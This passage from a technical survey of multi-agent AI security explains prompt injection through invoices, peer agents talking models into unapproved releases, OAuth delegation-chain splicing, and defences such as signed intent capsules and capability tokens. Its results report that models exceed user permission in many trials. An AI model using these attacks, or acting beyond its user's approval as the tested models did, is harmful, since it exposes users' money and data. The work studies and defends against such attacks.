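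The messages also differed in wording. The versions from the user and the document surrounded the command with pressure and attempts to override the model's rules, while the calling agent passed on only the command, to an agent whose sole job was to run commands. The models may have obeyed because they saw fewer warning signs or because running commands was their job, rather than because the sender was an agent. Separating these explanations would require sending the same words to the same agent and changing only the stated sender.

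A follow-up by Lupinacci and colleagues with three of the models suggests that the available tools strongly affect whether an agent runs a malicious command from another agent. When the second agent had only a tool for testing network connections, all three models ran the command if it came from a user or a document, but none did if it came from another agent. When the second agent had a file-search tool that could also start other programs, all three ran the command from the other agent.

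*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether a model stays within its user's permission when a peer with a verified identity urges it to go further. The model had to prepare a short factual brief with the help of other agents. A peer then asked it to release the brief outside the organisation. The user had not approved the release, and the model could see the record of what the user had approved.

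In one experiment, a model that had agreed to help prepare a brief later requested an unapproved release in 26 of 60 cases. When a peer cited that agreement as a reason to go ahead, the model requested the release in 58 of 60. The agreement had not covered a release, and the user's permission was the same in both conditions.

Boots then compared three ways of informing the model, each in 80 attacks:

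| What the model received | Unauthorised requests |
|---|---|
| The peer's verified identity | 38 of 80 |
| The same, plus a record of where the peer's claims came from | 61 of 80 |
| Verified identity, checked evidence and instructions to compare each action with the user's permission | 12 of 80 |

Adding the history of the peer's claims made the model more likely to exceed its permission. The experiment doesn't explain why. The history may have made the peer seem more credible, though it had no bearing on what the user allowed. Explicit checks greatly reduced the failures but still left 12. The table counts what the model requested, not what happened, because Boots had a gateway outside the model enforce the user's actual permissions in every condition. The results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, so the rates probably won't carry over to larger models.

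The relationship between agents may also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent ask another for unsafe content and found that agents assigned lower status complied more often. None of these experiments shows how much more readily a model obeys an agent than it obeys a person who makes the same request.

### Which control would have stopped which case?

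The table below applies four controls to the attacks in this section. "User's rights" means checking each action against what the original user may do. A "task-limited grant" permits only what the user's request needs, like the macaroon for paying Orbis $420. The entries are inferences from how each attack worked, because nobody has tested all four controls on these attacks.

| Case | Mutual TLS | Signed messages | User's rights | Task-limited grant |
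|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow ticket | No: both agents were genuine | No: the agents would have signed their own requests | No: the administrator may read and edit both tickets | Yes: sorting one ticket does not require reading another |
| ServiceNow impersonation | Yes, with a different key for each customer | Yes, with a different key for each customer | No: the system took the attacker for an administrator | No: the attacker could have requested a grant as the administrator |
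| Staff database leak | No: the agents were genuine | No: the database agent wrote the message itself | No: the user may see the private table | Yes: the question required neither the private table nor an email |
| Session smuggling, disclosure | No: the assistant meant to call this agent | No: the attacker can sign its own questions | No: the assistant only answered questions | Only if it also limits what the messages may contain |
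| Session smuggling, share purchase | No: the assistant meant to call this agent | No: the attacker can sign its own instructions | No: the user may buy shares | Yes: a news briefing does not require a purchase |
| Poisoned agent card | No: the card came from its real publisher | No: the publisher can sign the card | No: users may send out their own payment details | Yes, if it limits where the details may go |

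Checking the user's rights stops none of these attacks, because each one used or impersonated someone who had the necessary rights. The check still stops the $9,000 payment, and in Naik and colleagues' system it kept the attacker from requesting the private table directly.

The last column assumes that someone set narrow limits before any model read the hostile text. In the ServiceNow case, this would have been easy if the administrator had asked the agents to sort one particular ticket. If the administrator had asked them to sort every open ticket, they would have needed permission to read the confidential one too. The grant would then have stopped the copying only if it let them change only a ticket's category.

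## Signed intent: capsules and mandates, from 2025

A task-limited grant would have stopped most of those attacks, but someone has to record the task before any model reads hostile text. An ordinary access token is a poor record of it. *Agentic JWT* (2025) points out that services treat whoever carries a valid token as acting on the user's intent until the token expires, and that this assumption fails once a language model decides the steps as it runs. One proposed remedy is the intent capsule, a signed record of the approved goal and its limits, which software checks later actions against.

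### OWASP's list of December 2025

OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of web application security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Three of the ten entries apply directly to Maya's payment.

ASI01, agent goal hijack, covers attackers who change an agent's goal through text the agent reads, like the hidden text in Maya's invoice. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, the entry suggests considering intent capsules, which bind the goal and its limits to each execution. Approving the goal once at the start would not be enough, because the agent may read the hostile text later.

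ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that end up with more authority than they should have. In the talk *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, and the agent becomes a confused deputy. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds cases where a system checks authorisation at the start of a workflow, but that authorisation no longer holds when the agent acts. The $9,000 request falls under ASI03 because it relies on C's $50,000 limit.

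ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers messages that attackers forge, alter or replay. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* also lists replayed delegation messages, which can restore access that the original sender has since lost. SecureFlag, a security training company, recommends mutual authentication and signatures that cover both the message and its context. These measures would stop someone on the network from changing B's $420 order to $4,800, but they do not help if B's own model wrote $4,800.

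OWASP's wider guidance therefore combines several controls. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), they include mutual TLS between agents and an "Intent Gate", an enforcement point that checks tool calls before they run. Such a gate could check each call against a capsule.

### A capsule for Maya's payment

When Maya asks for the payment, A's harness turns her request into a form before B opens the invoice:

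```
{
  "goal": "Pay Orbis for invoice 881",
  "user": "maya",
  "audience": "payment-service",
  "actions": ["payment.create"],
  "payee": "supplier-register/orbis",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_amount": "420.00",
  "reference": "881",
  "expires": 1796475600,
  "nonce": "c41f07e2"
}
```

The goal is for people to read, and software uses the other fields. The payee field points to the account in the company's register of suppliers. If it contained only the name Orbis, a false invoice could give a new account number under that name. The nonce is a random value that identifies this capsule, so that nobody can use the capsule twice.

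Maya's phone or laptop shows her these fields. If she approves, the device puts the capsule in canonical form, computes its digest and signs the digest with a private key that never leaves the device. The capsule and signature then travel with the work through B and C. Both agents can read the capsule, but neither can change it without invalidating the signature. C can also log the digest as a short identifier for the approval it relied on.

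The payment service at C's connection to the bank, which checked the macaroon earlier, now makes five checks:

1. It puts the capsule in canonical form and computes the digest. It rejects a capsule that contains the same field twice, because one program might read the first payee and another the second.
2. It verifies the signature with the public key that the company has on file for Maya. A key that arrived with the capsule would not do, since an attacker could send their own.
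3. It checks that the capsule has not expired.
4. It looks for the nonce in its list of used ones.
5. It compares the proposed payment with the capsule, field by field.

The service should mark the nonce as used in the same step that accepts the payment. If it marked the nonce as soon as a capsule arrived, a fraudulent request from B would use up the capsule and block Maya's real payment. If it waited until after the payment, two copies arriving together could both succeed.

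| Check | $420 to Orbis | $9,000 to another account | $4,800 to another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, signature, expiry and nonce | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted action | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Payee | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Amount | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Result | Paid | Refused | Refused |

The payment service now refuses the $4,800 request, although it is within Maya's own limit, because she approved a different account and a smaller amount.

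The macaroon with two caveats also stopped this payment, but an attacker who took over A could have made a new macaroon without the caveats. A new capsule needs a signature from Maya's device, and anyone with her public key can check that signature.

A capsule does not replace the other controls. Maya could sign one for $9,000, so the service still has to look up her limit. The service must also require a capsule for every payment, or B could leave the capsule out. The capsule does not show which agents handled the work on the way. That requires signed records of each hop.

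### Who signs?

In the example, Maya's device signs. Other systems put the key elsewhere, which changes what the signature proves.

Bernstein's *Intent capsules* documents a working version in software that runs agents unattended, mostly on programming tasks. It gives this reason for using capsules: "Approving an unattended run approves a sentence, not a contract." After an operator approves a plan, the software compiles it into a capsule that lists the kinds of action the agent may take, the files it may change, the outside communication it may use, an expiry time and a reference to a cost limit. The capsule contains a digest of the goal instead of its text, so anyone who wants to read the goal needs a separate copy.

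The software uses a fixed table to classify each event in the agent's log as a kind of action, then compares those actions with the capsule. It doesn't use a language model, so checking the same log on different computers gives the same result. By default, the software reports a mismatch without blocking the action. That may be tolerable for a code change, which a programmer can undo, but a warning after a bank transfer is much less useful.

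Bernstein's software stores the capsule in a log protected by HMAC and signs its alerts with a key belonging to the installation. The operator has no key of their own in this process. The log is evidence that the installation recorded an approval, but anyone who obtained the HMAC key could add a false one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is closer to Maya's case because it deals with purchases. It calls its signed records mandates. When the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the user then approves them with a key on their device. When the user will be absent, they sign conditions in advance, and the agent chooses a purchase that meets them. With the first kind of mandate, Orbis would sign its account and the amount for invoice 881 before Maya does, so hidden text in a PDF could not alter either one.

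Mastercard released a related design, Verifiable Intent, as open source in March 2026 with Google, Fiserv and IBM as partners, according to KHSovereign's *Intent Provenance Protocol*, a page promoting a more general alternative. The design links several signatures. A card issuer or similar provider vouches for the user's public key, and the user signs the limits on the agent's purchases. If the agent buys without the user present, it also signs the purchase it chose. An investigator can then separate what the user allowed from what the agent did.

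| System | Who sets the limits | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's capsule | A's harness drafts them and Maya approves | Maya's device |
| Bernstein | Software, from the plan the operator approved | The installation |
| AP2, user present | The merchant, with the user's approval | The merchant, then the user's device |
| AP2, user absent | The user, in advance | The user's device |
| Verifiable Intent | The user | The provider, the user and, if it buys alone, the agent |

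A checker also has to establish whose key it is. An individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes an "Intent Token" that ties each action to limits that a human has declared and signed. A separate IETF draft, for a record of an agent's actions, includes the public key in the record and calls the signer's identity "self-attested". The payment service could not trace such a record to Maya unless the company had already linked the key to her.

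### Comparing fields and judging goals

Software can't decide whether a payment serves the goal "settle what we owe Orbis this month" as exactly as it can decide whether 4,800 is more than 420. McGuinness, in *The Mission Shaping Problem*, compares classifying intent with the way web browsers sort sites into trusted and untrusted zones. A browser only has to match an address against a pattern, but a program that classifies intent has to interpret open-ended language.

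*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "intent compilation" for turning a partly specified purpose into records that people can inspect and that limit what the software does. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes storing both structured fields, which the software follows, and the user's original words, which are kept as evidence. If the software inferred a limit that the user did not state, the record includes the source of the inference and the software's confidence in it. This is sensible, because after a disputed payment Maya could show that she never set the wrong limit.

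Three systems from 2026 show how much depends on the step from words to fields.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a gateway that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's message. Only that message can set the certificate's limits, so an attachment or a tool's output cannot add to them. The certificate can only narrow what the agent's standing permissions allow. The gateway hides tools the request doesn't need, then checks the contents of each call. For example, if a user asks for an entry of 23.50, the gateway blocks one for 2350.

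The certificate provides two separate guarantees. It can never grant more than the standing permissions, however badly a model has misread the request. It also keeps the agent within the request, but only if it captures the request correctly and the gateway knows what each tool really does. Both guarantees assume that every call goes through the gateway and that nobody has compromised the gateway.

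Their results follow this division. In a comparison that used correct certificates prepared in advance, a combined measure of exposure to unsafe tools and actions fell from 1 to 0. They also ran 306 trials in which language models handled the whole process. No unsafe action ran to completion, but the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates of 9% to 27%, all in drafts that it did not execute. An additional correction step eliminated these drafts, but at what Zhu and Wang call "substantial utility cost". They conclude that the main remaining problem is the precision of the certificates.

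Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, puts more of the burden on judging language. A central service, which is not itself a language model that follows instructions, signs a token for each delegation. It derives the first token's permissions from the user's role, and later tokens can only narrow them. It checks each new subtask against the original goal in three stages:

1. It rejects the subtask if it contains words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "exfiltrate".
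2. It asks a small language model whether the subtask contradicts the goal.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service overrules it when the subtask contains a harmless word such as "verify" and no suspicious ones.

When an agent acts, the service also compares each call with a list of permitted operations, and checks the type of output that comes back. Patil tested these checks on 516 scripted scenarios, of which 150 were attacks:

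| Checks in use | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% | 0% |
| Intent, with a model trained on 190 government examples | 88.3% | 0% |
| Permitted operations | 86.7% | 0% |
| Permitted operations and output types | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

The exact checks reach the perfect score without the intent check. The first row's 20 attacks match the number that contained obvious keywords, so the word list probably accounts for all of them. The 88.3% figure matches the average from a separate test on the training examples and seems to come from that test. It cannot be a share of this benchmark's 150 attacks, because 88.3% of 150 is not a whole number. The intent check caught 3 of the 23 attacks that Patil reworded to avoid detection.

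Avoiding false refusals was also harder than the zeros in the table suggest. The off-the-shelf model wrongly objected to 18% of legitimate subtasks until Patil rephrased the question, which cut the rate to 2%. Training the model to catch more attacks raised the rate to 12.3%, and only the third stage brought the system's rate to zero. That stage looks easy to exploit, because an injected instruction to "verify the supplier's new account with a payment of $4,800" contains one of the harmless words.

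Maya's case would probably pass the exact checks. Patil's list identifies each permitted operation by its method and web address, so a $4,800 payment counts as the same operation as a $420 one, and both return the same type of output. The decision would then depend on the intent check. Every attack in the benchmark used a forbidden operation or output type, so the results do not show how the system handles a permitted operation with the wrong payee or amount.

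Patil assumes that the central service is trustworthy and that at least one agent in each chain is honest. Patil's claim to fully cover nine of OWASP's ten risks also calls for caution, because the labels do not match OWASP's. For example, Patil lists ASI07 as unsafe code generation.

*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) mainly addresses models that adopt a goal nobody gave them, but the same mechanism applies to injected goals. The system sorts a request into one of a fixed set of types, then looks up what that type needs in a table that people maintain. There are at most 100 combinations of resource, operation and scope. A separate model scores how similar the type is to the user's original words, and by default the system rejects anything below 0.40. If the request passes these and later checks, the authorisation layer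 signs a single-use token that lasts 30 to 300 seconds.

In Xiang's tests, the success rate of attacks that changed the goal fell from 41.2% to 3.9%, and none of 10,000 adversarial trials bypassed the authorisation layer. The design assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the signing key, edit the table or find a route around that layer. The similarity score wouldn't help Maya much, because the real and false requests are both for payments and would get the same score. Xiang's sample token for a transfer has a limit of 500, which would stop the $4,800 payment, but it doesn't specify a payee, so an attacker could still ask for $420.

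These tests use different attacks and measures, so the three systems can't be ranked by their rates. For payments, though, the results all suggest that exact limits on the payee and amount provide most of the protection, and that a model's judgement of the goal is a weak substitute.

### Did Maya mean this payment?

The most serious objection to signed intent is that a signature proves only that certain data was signed with a particular key, not that the person read the data, understood it and intended this action.

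In the simplest case, an attacker has taken over A, and A's window shows Maya "$420 to Orbis" while her device receives a capsule for $4,800 to another account. If she approves without seeing what the device is about to sign, the false capsule will pass all five checks. The device therefore has to show the fields itself, taken from the data it will sign.

A truthful display doesn't help if something else has misled the user. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists this problem as ASI09 and describes it as confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. In another of its examples, an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. A capsule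 would record that approval faithfully. The IETF draft *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026) adds a record of the user's confirmation to the access token, which could help settle a dispute about what happened but would not have stopped the worker from approving.

The wording of a goal can also fit more than one purpose. Patil gives eight examples, including "Coordinate benefits information with partner agencies", which could describe normal processing or an unauthorised disclosure. Patil argues that no fixed procedure can classify such descriptions without error unless people have to write them in a formal language. The argument relies partly on an analogy with Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding what programs do, and Patil acknowledges that this is not a formal proof. The examples are convincing without the theorem, because a signature on a sentence that describes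 both purposes cannot show which one was meant.

Some goals are too vague to limit what an agent does. TrustAgenticAI, a proposal for signed mandates, gives "maintain financial solvency while preserving employee welfare" as an example of a goal that an accountable official might declare. Nobody could tell from that goal alone whether the company should pay Orbis $4,800, so the limits would have to come from the hard rules that the proposal pairs with such goals.

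Precise goals have the opposite problem, because they can block legitimate actions when plans change. If tax brings the invoice to $431, the payment service will correctly refuse it, and Maya will have to sign again. She could avoid this by setting the limit at $500, but that would let an attacker exploit the extra $80. Longer tasks may need new permissions at every stage. McGuinness notes that the right authority changes as a task moves from finding information to acting on it and then releasing the results, and warns that the mechanism for widening authority itself becomes a target. If A can amend the capsule when B reports a problem, an attacker could trigger an amendment with hidden text that makes B report one.

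The constraints may also change gradually as agents translate them. An IETF draft on the security of intents lists this drift among the risks of chains with several hops. The drift can't alter Maya's original capsule, but it can affect anyone who relies on B's summary instead of checking the capsule.

Each new approval also adds to the fatigue that NIST warned about. Zhu and Wang treat this fatigue as something an attacker can cause on purpose, by generating plausible drafts until the reviewer tires. The unsafe drafts in their trials did no harm because nobody executed them, but in a company, someone like Maya would have to review them at the end of the afternoon, when she is tired.

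### Templates, fresh approval and deny by default

The best way to handle vague wording is to avoid free text where possible. A company can give each routine task a template with a few fields, as in Maya's capsule, and accept nothing outside them. These templates are the formal language that Patil's argument allows. They suit invoices, which are all much alike, but it would be hard to write a useful one for negotiating a contract.

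A template needs values from the particular request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Intent Profile" that records what an agent is for, based on constraints from the organisation, the agent's role and its developer. Its benchmark distinguishes attacks from innocent requests that fall outside the agent's job. A profile for C could keep it from answering questions about holiday allowances, but the $420 and $4,800 payments would both fit the profile because making payments is C's job.

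When the values aren't known at the start, the user can approve a task in stages. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks. The first certificate allows only searching and displaying. The gateway issues a second certificate, for deletion, after the user chooses a record.

Maya could do the same when she asks A to pay whatever the company owes Orbis this month. Her first capsule would let B read invoices and prepare a list. She would then sign a second capsule for a specific amount, with the account taken from the supplier register. Hidden text could still put a false $4,800 invoice on the list, and she might approve it. But the money would go to Orbis's real account, so the attacker could not collect it and the company would have a good chance of recovering it.

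Staged approval works only if there are few stages. Zhu and Wang suggest limiting how many drafts an agent can create and giving reviewers the context for each one. The company could also let Maya approve small payments to known suppliers in batches, and ask her separately about any new account.

The last defence is to refuse anything that the user has not approved. Databricks' *Permission Isn't Purpose* demonstrates this with an agent that reads a hostile note in a data field and grants an outsider access to customer data. The agent had permission to make every call, so it passed the identity check. Databricks then added a task-based policy that set each tool to allow, ask or deny. The agent could read data, needed approval to change a dashboard and could not grant access, so the same attack failed.

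In that product, the agent drafts the policy from the user's plain description and the user approves it. This saves work, but if the agent reads the hostile note before drafting, it could write the outsider's access into the policy, and the user would have to notice it.

Refusing by default also blocks legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. For a payment this is usually acceptable, because delaying Maya by a few minutes is better than risking $4,800 of the company's money on a wrong approval. It is less attractive for an agent that edits hundreds of files in a night, because each unexpected refusal could stop the job until morning. That may be why Bernstein's capsules only warn unless the operator chooses to block.

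## Forged delegation chains and tokens that can only narrow, 2026

Maya's capsule shows what she approved, but not which agents handled her request. C can learn that only from the nested act claims in its token, which the authorisation server writes and signs. In February, Chiradeep (2026) warned the IETF's OAuth mailing list that an attacker could get an honest server to sign a chain of agents that never existed. The attached paper, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, calls this chain splicing. The attacker has to control one agent that receives tokens in its normal work, but doesn't have to break a signature or take over the server.

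### Maya's token and Leo's agent

Suppose the attacker controls B. Leo, the company's finance director, has an assistant agent, M, that passes work to a treasury agent, N. Suppose also that C now pays only registered suppliers when B calls, but will pay a new account when N calls. The token exchange standard permits this rule because the rule depends only on the current actor.

The attack then runs as follows:

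1. B holds the token that A sent it. Maya is the subject, B is the audience and A is the actor.
2. B gets hold of a token that identifies N. It might find one in a shared log. If the attacker controls N as well, N can simply log in with its own credentials and hand over the result.
3. B asks the server for an exchange, with Maya's token as the subject token and N's as the actor token.
4. The server checks each token separately and finds both genuine. The standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task.
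5. The server signs a new token for use at C:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "payment-agent-C",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-N",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The token falsely shows that A passed Maya's request to N. A has never called N, and N has only ever worked for Leo. B made the request but does not appear in the token. Maya's $5,000 limit still applies, so C would refuse to send $9,000. But C could send $4,800 to the attacker's new account, and the record would lead investigators to N.

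In another example from the paper, a routine software release uses the identity of an agent reserved for emergencies and so avoids the approvals that an emergency change needs. Chiradeep used two AI models, Claude and Gemini, to develop and check these arguments, which are based on the text of the standard. The paper reports no test on a real server. It establishes that the standard allows the attack, but not how many products are vulnerable.

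### Do existing checks already prevent it?

Several existing checks would stop this splice, but all of them are optional.

C can compare the current actor in the token with the caller's certificate. The token names N and the certificate names B, so C would refuse the request. The check fails if the attacker also controls N, because N can then present the token with its own certificate.

The server can check that the audience of the subject token matches the subject of the actor token. Maya's token is for B and the actor token belongs to N, so the server would refuse the exchange. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents that act for users, replied on the list that her group was already evaluating this rule.

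The server can also enforce the may_act claim, which names the party allowed to become the actor. Keycloak's delegation preview does this and would reject the exchange.

Chiradeep recommends checking both the audience and may_act, because B can get around the audience check. B first asks the server for a new token with N as its audience, saying that it wants N's help. N can then exchange that token because the audience matches. The resulting chain may be accurate, since B did pass the work to N, but nobody has decided that N may work for Maya. The server has to make that decision before it issues the token for N.

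Dissanayaka pointed out that nobody can list all the permitted agents in advance, because an agent may not discover which helper it needs until halfway through a task. Her group was considering checking each new delegation and messaging the user if the helper posed a high risk.

Even the simple audience check gets complicated if the company runs many copies of B, because the token may name "agent-b-service" as its audience while the copy that presents it is "agent-b-instance-47". A token may also list several audiences, which weakens the check, or none, which makes the check impossible.

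Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more sceptical. Chiradeep had cited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, as a precedent. Lombardo replied that the flaw arose because the service accepted unsigned tokens and did not check which customer they belonged to. Chiradeep conceded that the parallel was weaker than first presented. Lombardo also argued that each server should decide for itself whether the risk of accepting an exchange is acceptable. He thought the standard could use more security guidance but not more mandatory rules, and that a format for chains belonged in a separate draft.

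Chiradeep then made a smaller request, that the standard at least name the attacks. To Chiradeep's knowledge, no mainstream server checks that a chain is genuine, "because nobody told them to look". The request is hard to object to, because developers can't weigh a risk they don't know about.

According to the paper, a false history can do harm even though the standard labels earlier actors "informational only", because companies still use the history in audits. That label is an even weaker objection in Maya's case, because the false name is the current actor's, and the standard lets C rely on that name.

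### Signing each hop

Even with better checks at the server, C would still have to rely on the server's account of what happened. Other proposals add evidence for each hop. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Addepalli, 2026), dated 25 February and so earlier than the warning, proposed replacing the nested act claim with a tamper-evident record. Another IETF draft, on actor receipts, adds a linked series of signed receipts that record which server added each actor.

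*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim, which appears alongside the `act` claim in the same token. It lists one record per hop, newest first. Each record names the agent that delegated, the agent that received the authority and the time. It may also contain the permissions, a machine-readable policy and a human-readable summary. The server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. Together, the two signatures prevent a compromised server from inventing a hop and an agent from later denying that it delegated.

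The permissions must stay the same or narrow at each hop. For high-risk operations, such as financial transactions, the server should ask the user before it approves the delegation. Maya would then see that B wanted to involve N. If she approved, the new record would name B as the delegator. To keep its name out of the record, B would need one that shows A delegating to N, but only A's key could produce the recommended signature.

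But each signature covers only its own record, and the required fields don't include the user. A genuine record of M delegating to N would therefore look the same if someone copied it from Leo's chain into Maya's. Only the server's signature on the whole token ties the records together. Copying an identifier for Maya's original approval into every record would help, but the draft does not require this in every deployment. The first version of the draft by Liu and colleagues expires on 8 December 2026.

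In June 2026, Prasad and colleagues published a revised design with six profiles. In the three "declared" profiles, C relies on the server's word for the chain. The three "verified" profiles add signatures from the agents:

1. When Maya's task starts, the server gives it a random identifier, which stays the same throughout.
2. Before B calls C, B signs a step proof. This covers the identifier, the state that the server accepted at the previous hop, the actors that B may know about, and the intended recipient.
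3. The server checks the proof and issues a token with a cumulative commitment, a value that ties B's proof to the earlier accepted steps.

An attacker who takes a token for N from a log can't use it here without N's private key, which is needed to sign a proof for Maya's task. Even with that key, the attacker couldn't validly extend the chain from A's token, because each token must identify exactly one recipient that may do so, and A's token identifies B.

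The profiles also differ in how much of the chain C can see. With full disclosure, C sees A and B. With subset disclosure, the server decides which actors C sees, and it may hide them all. With actor-only disclosure, C sees only B. Prasad and colleagues suggest actor-only disclosure for a bank's payment pipeline. The server can keep the full history for investigators, but C can't apply a rule about A if the token it receives doesn't mention A.

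Hiding actors safely requires this kind of commitment. According to Chiradeep's paper, a chain that a server has shortened for privacy looks the same in an ordinary token as one that an attacker has spliced.

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) instead puts the whole history in one token (Dalugoda, 2026). A root signature covers the user's identity, her request, her limits and the current session. Each hop adds a signature over the root signature, all the earlier hops and the new one. A hop copied from Leo's token will not verify in Maya's, because its signature covers Leo's root signature. Changing an earlier hop also breaks every signature after it. But an agent can drop the most recent hops, and the signatures on the shorter chain will remain valid.

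The design calls for each agent to sign its own hop, but version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature. Dalugoda accepts that a signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the agent took part. Using one key also means that B can add a hop only with the issuer's help or a copy of the key. If B had a copy, an attacker who took over B could rewrite the entire token, including Maya's part. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in version 0.2.

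Anyone with the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time can check an HDP token without a network connection. They can also read all of it, because HDP signs the contents but does not encrypt them. Removing Maya's details would invalidate the root signature.

| Design | Who signs for a hop | What C can read |
|---|---|---|
| Nested act claims | The server, for the token as a whole | The agents that the server lists |
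| delegation_chain | The server, and preferably the delegating agent | Every agent, with any policy or summary for its hop |
| Verified actor chain | The agent making the call | All the agents, some of them or only the caller |
| HDP 0.1 | The issuer | Maya's identifier, her stated request, and every agent with a summary of its action |

None of these designs detects the hidden text in Maya's invoice, because an agent B that has been misled still signs its own hop, and the chain accurately records that the request went from A to B to C. Dalugoda adds that the summary in such a hop may misdescribe what the agent is doing.

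### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

With token exchange, B has to contact the server each time it passes on a narrower token. Macaroons avoid this, but any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit, an open token format, solves that problem with public-key signatures.

A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The issuer writes the first, and anyone who holds the token can add another without contacting the issuer. Linked signatures prevent a holder from changing the earlier blocks. A service with the issuer's public key can check the token but can't use that key to create one.

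The blocks contain conditions in Datalog, a small logic language. This one sets an expiry time:

```
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T13:00:00Z;
```

The service supplies facts such as the current time, and the conditions in every block must hold. Adding a block can therefore only narrow what the token allows.

Prakash uses Biscuit as the basis of AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, and adds identities for agents and rules for sending the token over MCP and A2A. For Maya's payment, an AIP token might look like this in outline:

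```
Block 0  authority    for Maya    payment tool, budget $5,000, depth 3
Block 1  delegation   A to B      budget $420, "pay invoice 881"
Block 2  delegation   B to C      budget $420, "send payment to Orbis"
Block 3  completion   by C        completed, hash of the result
```

The authority block sets the limits for the whole chain, including how many times agents may delegate. Each delegation block names the two agents, keeps or narrows the limits, and gives a reason. The optional completion block records the result and the cost. C writes this block about its own work, so it proves only what C reported. The agent that delegated the work or an outside checker can add a signed confirmation.

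A block from Leo's token isn't valid in Maya's, so splicing fails. But B can add a block that delegates to N without any server's approval, as long as the depth limit allows it.

The standard settings are also too coarse for this payment. Prakash recommends as the default the simplest of AIP's three policy profiles, which limits the tool, budget, depth and expiry but not the payee, so a false request for $420 to another account would pass. A more expressive profile could name Orbis as the payee. The budget is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, so C would need its own record of payments to catch a second payment of $420.

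In OAuth token exchange, nested act claims record the authorization chain if the server includes them, but they lack a separate signature for each hop. Prakash's statement that token exchange produces a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain" therefore needs correction.

### What the AIP tests covered

Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to an AIP token. After five delegations, the token was about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes, depending on the software library, and took less than a millisecond to check.

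In a test with two agents making live calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. The cryptography therefore takes little time compared with a model call. The test consisted of ten runs on a single computer, so it didn't measure how AIP performs between data centres or under heavy use.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. These were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times:

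| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool that the token does not permit | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Using a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

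The repetition adds little, because a correct signature check gives the same answer every time. The two attacks that only AIP caught break rules that ordinary JWTs do not have. Any non-empty text satisfies the rule about reasons. No attack in the test involved a misled agent acting within its permissions, as in the $4,800 payment. Prakash says the token cannot prevent such misuse.

### AgentCap's chain of capabilities

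AIP checks what a token allows, but not whether someone has cancelled it since. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that checks both. A policy engine outside the model issues a short-lived token for each approved tool call. An agent may delegate part of this authority to another agent in the same session, under these conditions:

```
a' = a    r' = r    b' ≤ b    e' ≤ e    d' < d
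```

Primed letters refer to the new token and unprimed letters to its parent. The action a and the resource r must stay the same. The number of permitted calls b and the expiry time e may not increase, and the remaining delegation depth d must fall. So if the original token covers transfers to anyone, B can't delegate a token that covers only transfers to Orbis. The policy engine would have to issue a more specific token in the first place.

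When an agent calls a tool, a gateway in front of the tool starts with the newest delegation and works back. At each hop it checks the signature, compares the limits with the parent's, and checks that nobody has revoked the token. Then it checks the policy engine's signature on the original token. It never relies on the result of an earlier check, so revoking one token disables everything that depends on it. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds.

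In controlled tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two standard collections of prompt injection attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
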